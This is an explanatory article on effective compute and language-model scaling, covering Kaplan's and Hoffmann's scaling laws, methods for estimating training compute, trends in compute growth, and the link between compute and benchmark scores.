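# Effective compute: how much of language-model progress comes from training compute

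## Training compute, scaling laws and the claim made for them

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting a mathematical function to improve its predictions on a very large collection of writing. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the number used for the largest models has grown by many factors of ten since the early 2010s. The models have become far more capable over the same period, and many researchers attribute this mainly to the growth in computation.

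Training methods and training data have improved too, so a given number of operations now yields a better model than it once did. *Effective compute* combines both kinds of growth in one measure by multiplying the number of operations used in training by a factor for the efficiency of the method and the data. Researchers use it to compare models, explain past progress and make forecasts, but they disagree about how far to rely on it.

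### The basic quantities

A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it, and N is the number of parameters. A *token* is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one, and D is the number of tokens a model processes in training. In the data behind the first scaling laws, 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. *Training compute*, also called raw compute, is the total FLOP used to train a model, without adjustment for efficiency. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, or about six operations for each of the model's N parameters on each of the D training tokens. Two of the six come from making the prediction, which uses each parameter in one multiplication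 and one addition. The other four come from working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the prediction.

*Pretraining* is the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. *Post-training* covers everything after that, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. *Inference* is the use of the finished model. It takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters, so a model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter of the compute per token.

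Researchers measure success in pretraining by the *loss*, where lower is better. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large sample. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% on the correct token. Losses are comparable only on the same text split into tokens the same way, and they don't directly measure what a model can do.

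### Kaplan's scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute. Kaplan and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of the Transformer type, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When neither of the other two quantities was a bottleneck, loss fell as a *power law* in each of the three:

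- with parameters, as 1/N^0.076
- with data, as 1/D^0.095
- with compute, when spent in the best way, as 1/C^0.050

Because the exponents are small, the loss falls slowly with scale. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2^20 (about a million) times the compute.

Equal steps of improvement therefore take equal *multiples* of compute, so each step requires more additional compute than the last. Going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP takes 9 × 10^23 extra operations, and the next tenfold increase takes ten times that. This is why charts of AI progress put compute on a logarithmic axis, and why researchers talk about it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

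The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude with no visible bend, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. With the parameter count fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. That finding did much to make scale look like the main quantity to track, at least within one family of designs.

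The other practical result was a recommendation for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. Since C ≈ 6ND, a bigger model means less data when the budget is fixed. Kaplan's team recommended putting most of any increase into size, so that ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. This seems odd because the exponents show loss falling faster with data than with parameters, a puzzle that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. Part of the explanation is that larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

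### Hoffmann's correction

Developers followed the advice. By 2021 the largest models had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, and nearly all of them had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then showed that the split was wrong. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. One was to train models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and pick out the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets, vary the model size within each, and look for the bottom of the resulting valley. For the last they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

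L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the added loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The five constants come from the fit and apply to one kind of model and one kind of data.

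All three methods led to nearly the same recommendation, to increase model size and training data in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens. For the amounts of compute used at the time, this meant around 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why their results differed from those of Kaplan's team. The first was the training schedule, which normally makes each adjustment smaller towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for all its models, so readings taken early in a run looked worse than those from a short run with a suitable schedule would have. This made small amounts of data look less useful than they are. The second was that most of Kaplan's models were very small, many under 100 million parameters, and the best-loss curve bends slightly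 as models grow. Later work attributed part of the difference to whether the parameter count includes the tables that convert tokens into numbers. In a direct test at 10^21 FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model built to Hoffmann's recipe beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model built to Kaplan's.

Hoffmann's formula also needed correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 usable training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula. The published constants fitted the data badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper. The published error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have required some 600,000 training runs. These problems arose because the fitting software had stopped too early and Hoffmann's paper had rounded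 the exponents too coarsely.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |

With the corrected constants, the formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. B is still loosely determined, with a standard error of about 1,300. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another flaw in the original paper. Its parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those computed from the models' dimensions. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got a ratio near 20 each time, so the recommendation seems more robust than the constants first published for it. It depends on the data, however, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better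 data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. It also minimises loss only for a given training budget and doesn't account for inference. A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model for longer, because inference then costs less.

The formula also refines the rule about equal steps. If a developer always splits the budget optimally, the part of the loss above the fixed floor E falls as a power of compute with exponent ab/(a + b). With the corrected constants the exponent is 0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that training can still remove.

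### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann's team worked at DeepMind, which had already trained a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher. They estimated Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP and calculated that the best model for that much compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then used the same amount of compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. The predicted losses in the table come from applying the formula, with the corrected constants, to both models.

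| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Training compute by the 6ND rule | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

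Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla is smaller and was trained on more text. Its smaller size raises the predicted loss a little, but the extra data lowers it more, leaving the penalties for limited size and limited data almost equal. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.03 lower than Gopher's, but its test results were noticeably better. On MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

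Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens and a different mix of sources, and some of its advantage may come from these differences. The comparison also covers only one pair of models at that scale. Still, the two models used about the same raw compute and clearly differed in capability, so capability must depend on more than raw compute, even when a single laboratory trains both models within a short time.

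### Effective compute

Suppose a developer finds a new training method that reaches the same capability as an older, reference method with a third of the compute. The new method's *efficiency multiplier* is 3. If the developer trains a model with it on 10^25 FLOP, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because that is what the reference method would have needed to produce an equally capable model. In general:

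effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

Some papers call the multiplier a compute-equivalent gain. The blog post *Compute Multipliers* calls it a compute multiplier, the term Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used in interviews. It compares a 20% gain in efficiency to having 20% more chips. According to the post, Amodei counts undisclosed multipliers among his company's most valuable secrets.

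Anything that lowers the compute needed for a given result can raise the multiplier, including better network designs, better optimisers, better data and a better split of compute between model size and training data. Chinchilla used about the same raw compute as Gopher but split it better, so it has a multiplier above 1 relative to Gopher's recipe and more effective compute.

A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains compute multipliers with a graph. Training compute is on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability is on the vertical axis. The reference method appears as a rising line, and a better method appears as another line to its left. The horizontal gap between the two is the multiplier. If the lines are parallel, the gap is the same everywhere and one number describes the improvement. If the new method's line is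 steeper, the gap widens with scale, so the method might have a multiplier of 2 in a small experiment and 10 in a large run. Such a gain is scale-dependent, and its multiplier means little unless the author also gives the amount of compute at which it applies.

The comparison is also difficult when the newer model does something the older method never did at any affordable scale, because the gap on the graph then has to come from extending the old line far beyond the data. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) give the example of a 2013 method for playing video games, which could easily have needed a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more, to play Go equally well. They write that in extreme cases such a comparison produces an astronomical number without much meaning.

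### Where the idea came from

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made the growth of training compute widely known. It estimated how many operations were used to train well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and found that the number had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. It named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of progress, and focused on compute because it is unusually easy to measure. It called the compute used to train a single model "the number most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". A later forum note, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the earlier trend would have given about ten doublings.

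Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known historical argument for this idea in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over seventy years of research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he argued that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made short-term gains, and were then overtaken by general methods that could use more computation. The essay contains no measurements. The choice of method still matters in his argument, because he values the two methods that won, search and learning, for continuing to improve as computation gets cheaper.

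Effective compute appears as a quantity in Hernandez and Brown's paper. Danny Hernandez had also worked on the 2018 analysis. They measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet's accuracy and found that by 2018 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 25. They multiplied that by the 300,000-fold growth in raw compute to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. They asked how much compute it would have taken to reach the capabilities of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. The factor of 25 comes from image classification, but the 7.5-million-fold figure also covers games and language, for which they thought 25 was probably too low.

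The term took on its present role through Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on AI "takeoff", the speed at which AI improves as it approaches and passes human-level ability. Davidson defined effective compute as software times physical compute, so one FLOP used with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten used with 2020 software. A set of slides on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, states without qualification the central premise that the effective compute used to train an AI determines its capability. The report treats this as a modelling assumption, and also assumes that human-level AI will come from improving and scaling up present approaches, with no wholly new one needed.

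### The claim in three parts

"Compute is the main driver of AI progress" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the others. The claim breaks down into three statements:

1. Effective compute largely determines how capable a model is.
2. Raw training compute accounts for the larger part of the growth in effective compute.
3. Compute is therefore a better guide to a model's capability than its release date.

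If statement 1 is right, two models with the same effective compute should be about equally capable, whether they used a large compute budget or an efficient method. Testing this requires an efficiency multiplier measured on other models or other tasks, because if a researcher calculates a model's multiplier from its own test scores, its effective compute will match those scores by construction.

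Because effective compute is the product of raw compute and efficiency, the shares in Statement 2 have to be counted in orders of magnitude. If a developer uses ten times as much raw compute and also adopts the method with a multiplier of 3, effective compute grows thirtyfold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, of which 1.0 comes from raw compute and 0.5 from efficiency. In Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018, raw compute supplied about 5.5 of 6.9 orders of magnitude. They thought their efficiency figure was too low, however, so they remained unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more. The answer can also depend on the period, and on whether the comparison follows frontier models (those among the most capable at their release) or models of a fixed size.

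Statement 3 could be false even if the first two statements are true, so its "therefore" needs a separate check. Raw compute leaves out efficiency. A release date gives some information about both, because compute budgets have tended to grow as methods improved, but it doesn't distinguish a large model from a small one released in the same month. Whether raw compute, effective compute or the release date predicts best also depends on how accurately outsiders can know each one, and of the three, developers routinely publish only the date.

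## Estimating the compute used to train a model

Few developers state how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can count the operations that the training required or the operations that the developer's chips could have performed while they ran. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its public database of AI models, describes both methods. Epoch prefers the first method when enough details are available, because the second usually requires a guess about how much of the chips' capacity the developer used.

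### Counting the operations

The operation count estimates training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. D includes repeats, so text that a developer trains on four times is counted four times.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs, 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

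6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure in its table of models above 10^25 FLOP.

N should include only the parameters used in the arithmetic. A model's tables for converting tokens into numbers are parameters too, but looking up an entry takes almost no compute, so counting them inflates the estimate for small models. The original Transformer of 2017 had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Without the 62 million parameters in the lookup tables, the rule gives 6.8 × 10^18, close to Epoch AI's figure. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the tables are too small a share to make much difference.

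A bigger error is possible with a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so N has to be the number of *active* parameters, the ones that a single token uses. Developers often advertise the total instead. If a model has 400 billion parameters and only 40 billion are active, using the total in the rule overestimates the compute by a factor of about ten.

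The rule also leaves out part of the computation for *attention*, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate the tokens in a text to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, so the rule underestimates the compute used to train on very long documents.

### Counting the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

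Peak speed is the most operations per second that the chip can perform, according to its maker. It depends on the number format, since chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format common in training. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

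Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours of training for Llama 3.1 405B. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so at 40% utilisation the estimate is:

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is 16% higher than the operation count. Utilisation of 30% to 50% gives estimates from 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25, and the two methods agree at 35%. The choice of method makes little difference to the estimate for a model as well documented as this one.

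Most models are less well documented, and each missing detail adds uncertainty to the estimate. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for one week on a single chip but didn't give the number format, which Epoch AI estimates could change the result by a factor of four. Epoch gives each entry in its database one of three labels, each representing a 90% interval. A "confident" figure should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within 10 and a "speculative" one to within 31.

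### Working backwards from test scores

Many commercial developers disclose neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. Epoch estimates the training compute of these models from their benchmark scores. It takes models whose training compute it knows, plots their scores on a benchmark against compute, and fits an S-shaped curve. It then uses the curve to find the amount of compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. Epoch repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median of the estimates.

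To test this method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

An estimate made this way is a capability measurement expressed in FLOP. It will be too high if the developer's methods are unusually good and too low if they are poor. Epoch tries to limit this error by using only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. In its documentation, Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates are themselves derived from those scores. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini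 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are all of this kind, so a researcher could easily include them by mistake and find a tighter relationship than there is.

### Published estimates

| Model | Epoch's estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | second-hand reports of hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | published parameters and tokens |
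| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | hardware, training time and company statements |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 246 million H100-hours | Grok 3's resources, scaled up on the basis of company statements |

Epoch uses its estimate of GPT-4's training compute as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label means the true value could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, though few people who quote the estimate mention this range.

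Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, and used that figure to calculate the electricity use and the cost, which it put at $490 million. At 30–50% utilisation, those hours come to between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is slightly less than Epoch's figure for Grok 3, even though Epoch estimated Grok 4's hours by scaling up Grok 3's resources. The two estimates presumably rest on different assumptions about speed or utilisation, and they are too rough to measure how much compute xAI added between the models.

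Epoch lists 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It gives no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes those eight because their developers had enough hardware and the models performed well enough.

### How fast training compute has grown

Individual errors matter less for a trend that covers several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI fitted growth rates to models released up to May 2024 and recommends summarising them as four to five times a year. The rate depends on which models are in the sample:

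| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest at any time | after about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | after about mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

The 9.5-fold rate is high because language models started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around 2020. The estimate of slower growth after 2018 depends on whether it includes two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used a great deal of compute to simulate games. Epoch left them out of its 4.2-fold estimate, and including them lowers it to 3.3-fold.

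Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, compared with every 3.4 months in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. Epoch also checked the rate against the biggest models of 2023. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of four to five times a year predicts 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 lies within that range. An error of a factor of 3 in a single estimate is equivalent to less than ten months of growth at the fourfold rate, while an error of a factor of 31 is equivalent to about two and a half years.

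In a separate analysis of the ten largest models at any time since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into three components. The number of chips per run grew 1.69 times a year, the length of runs 1.53 times and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth came from more chips and 33% from longer runs, both of which cost developers more money, and 27% came from faster chips. Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because some models lack data on some components. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but Epoch left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

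The growth rate of compute in the largest training runs can't simply be applied to the most capable models, because the largest runs have not always produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs grew about five-fold a year. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. The article gives no FLOP figure for either model.

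### What belongs in the count

The standard methods suit models trained on a fixed collection of text in one long run. Recent models fit this description less well.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts it according to how they turn out. Writing a token takes about 2N operations and training on it another 6N, but developers rarely publish how many tokens the model wrote or how many of them it trained on. The hardware method is also harder to apply here, because chips work less efficiently while the model is writing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The same number of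 chip-hours can therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations.

When reinforcement learning was a small part of training, uncertainty about its compute made little difference to the estimated total. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the added training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. That thirty-fold range changes the total by less than a third. Reinforcement learning's share has since grown at some companies. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (The Information) that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

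A developer can also train a model on text generated by another model, the *teacher*. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which come from a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the teacher's trillion tokens takes another 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which more than doubles the total to 1.5 × 10^24. Counting the teacher's training as well brings the total to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 55 times the compute used to train the small model alone.

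Whether to include the teacher's training compute in a small model's total depends on what the total is for. Someone who wants to know what it would take to build the small model from nothing needs to include it. Someone comparing the cost of two training runs may not, especially if the teacher already existed for other reasons and served many students. Epoch AI asks whether to count the compute of larger models that write training data for smaller ones, but leaves the question open. Outsiders often can't find out whether a larger model was involved. Dario Amodei said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but developers seldom disclose even that. The teacher can also belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

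The largest omission is research. Before a final training run, a company tries out methods at smaller scales, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
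| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, come from their stock market listing documents. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of figures it showed to investors, and includes an assumption by Epoch about how the company spread its research costs over time. To calculate the share for final runs, Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP of released models into dollars at an assumed utilisation and rental price, so errors in the FLOP estimates carry over to the share. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and falls to 12.2% if all of them are excluded from the final runs.

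These are shares of spending, and research probably gets fewer operations per dollar because chips sit idle between experiments and during failed jobs. Final runs would then make up a larger share of operations than of spending, but utilisation would have to differ greatly for 10% of the spending to buy most of the compute. A final-run estimate measures the compute used to train one model, and is a poor guide to how much the laboratory needed to develop the training method. The two can move in opposite directions. Epoch thinks GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's but its total development compute was probably larger, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

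### The case of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size or the amount of data it trained on. Published estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of more than 60.

The lowest estimate is Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch marks as low-precision and appears to have derived from benchmark scores. By October 2025, Epoch had better evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Epoch used these ranges to estimate cost and didn't convert them to FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26, about two to nine times the figure Epoch lists.

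Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4.0 × 10^27, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They applied the 6ND rule to parameter and token counts. For large proprietary models, they took these counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates and the only source they knew of. Their figure is 62 times the one in Epoch's table and almost nine times the table's largest estimate, which is for Grok 3.

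This number is hard to reconcile with the hardware. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need more than three years to carry out 4.0 × 10^27 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $5.6 billion, more than Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute in 2024. A less precise number format could roughly double the chips' speed, but that would still leave a large gap. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model and the website gives its total parameter count, the rule would overstate its compute, but OpenAI hasn't published the model's design.

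The best-supported estimate for GPT-4.5 is therefore 1–6 × 10^26 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the website's estimates are very uncertain, and they repeated their analysis without the 16 models that depend on them. The GPT-4.5 figure still affects their main comparison, which uses it as the end point when estimating how much progress came from compute and how much from efficiency.

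### The frontier models of 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch's capability index with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The summary doesn't give training compute for any of the three, and Epoch's other summaries up to mid-November 2026 don't give it for any model released that year, so this source has no 2026 figures to compare with those for GPT-4 and Grok 3.

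Spending and chip sales are better documented than the compute used in individual training runs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending was growing four-fold a year and OpenAI's three-fold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But these totals also cover research and running finished models for customers, and companies don't disclose how much went into any one training run.

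The remaining evidence comes from projections. In 2025 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also extrapolated that about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, a level that Grok 3 was the first in its data to reach. If training compute grows four to five times a year from Grok 3's estimate in February 2025, the largest run by September 2026 would use 4–6 × 10^27 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues' figure for GPT-4.5, which came out 19 months before that date, is already at the bottom of that range. But GPT-5 fell well short of the trend, so the release of a new flagship in 2026 is weak evidence that its developer used that much compute.

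## Relating capability to training compute

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but the claim that compute drives progress is about what models can do. Researchers measure that with *benchmarks*, sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as MMLU. They often predict a benchmark score from compute in two steps. A scaling law predicts loss from compute, and a second fitted curve predicts the score from that loss.

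### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is a useful middle step because it reflects both a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several groups that found that two models with the same pretraining loss tend to get the same benchmark scores, even if one is larger and the other trained on more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a stronger result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. In their tests, the relationship between loss and capability held across changes in model size, network design and even the method of splitting text into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same.

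Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different benchmark scores. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending for a passage. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. Frontier developers train on different data and seldom publish it, so their losses would be hard to compare even if outsiders had them. Comparisons between companies therefore rely on benchmark scores.

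### Why scores follow an S-curve

A score can't rise above 100% or stay much below what guessing would give. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, it typically starts flat, climbs and flattens again. The usual formula for this shape is

score = σ(s × log(training compute) + t), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant s sets how steeply the curve rises and t sets where it rises, and both differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) first rescales the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 0.5.

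On this curve, multiplying compute by a given amount always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The compute multiple that raises one model's score from 50% to 67% raises another's from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%. A 17-point gain is easy to see, but a few lucky guesses or mislabelled questions can obscure a one-point gain. So each benchmark is informative only over part of the compute range, and a test that most new models answer almost perfectly is a poor measure of recent progress.

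### Predicting scores across model families

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) used S-curves to predict scores from compute for publicly available models by different developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as "moderately predictable". It also cites Owen for the point that forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve, because scores near the floor give little indication of when they will start to rise.

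Owen's approach puts models with different training recipes on one compute axis, which treats a FLOP as equally productive for every developer. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to account for the differences. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models (models before post-training) from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trains at several sizes with much the same recipe.

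Ruan and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first average, roughly a model's overall score, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, one weighted towards mathematics and code and one towards programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each family, the overall score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in that score (R² > 0.9). They concluded that families share the same few underlying capabilities but differ in how efficiently they turn compute into them.

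Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute and predicting the scores of the 30 larger ones. They deliberately included tasks, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, on which earlier researchers had seen ability appear suddenly at a certain scale. With this many models, the sudden jumps looked like steep but smooth S-curves. Predictions from the underlying capabilities had a much lower mean squared error on the larger models than predictions from raw compute. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results.

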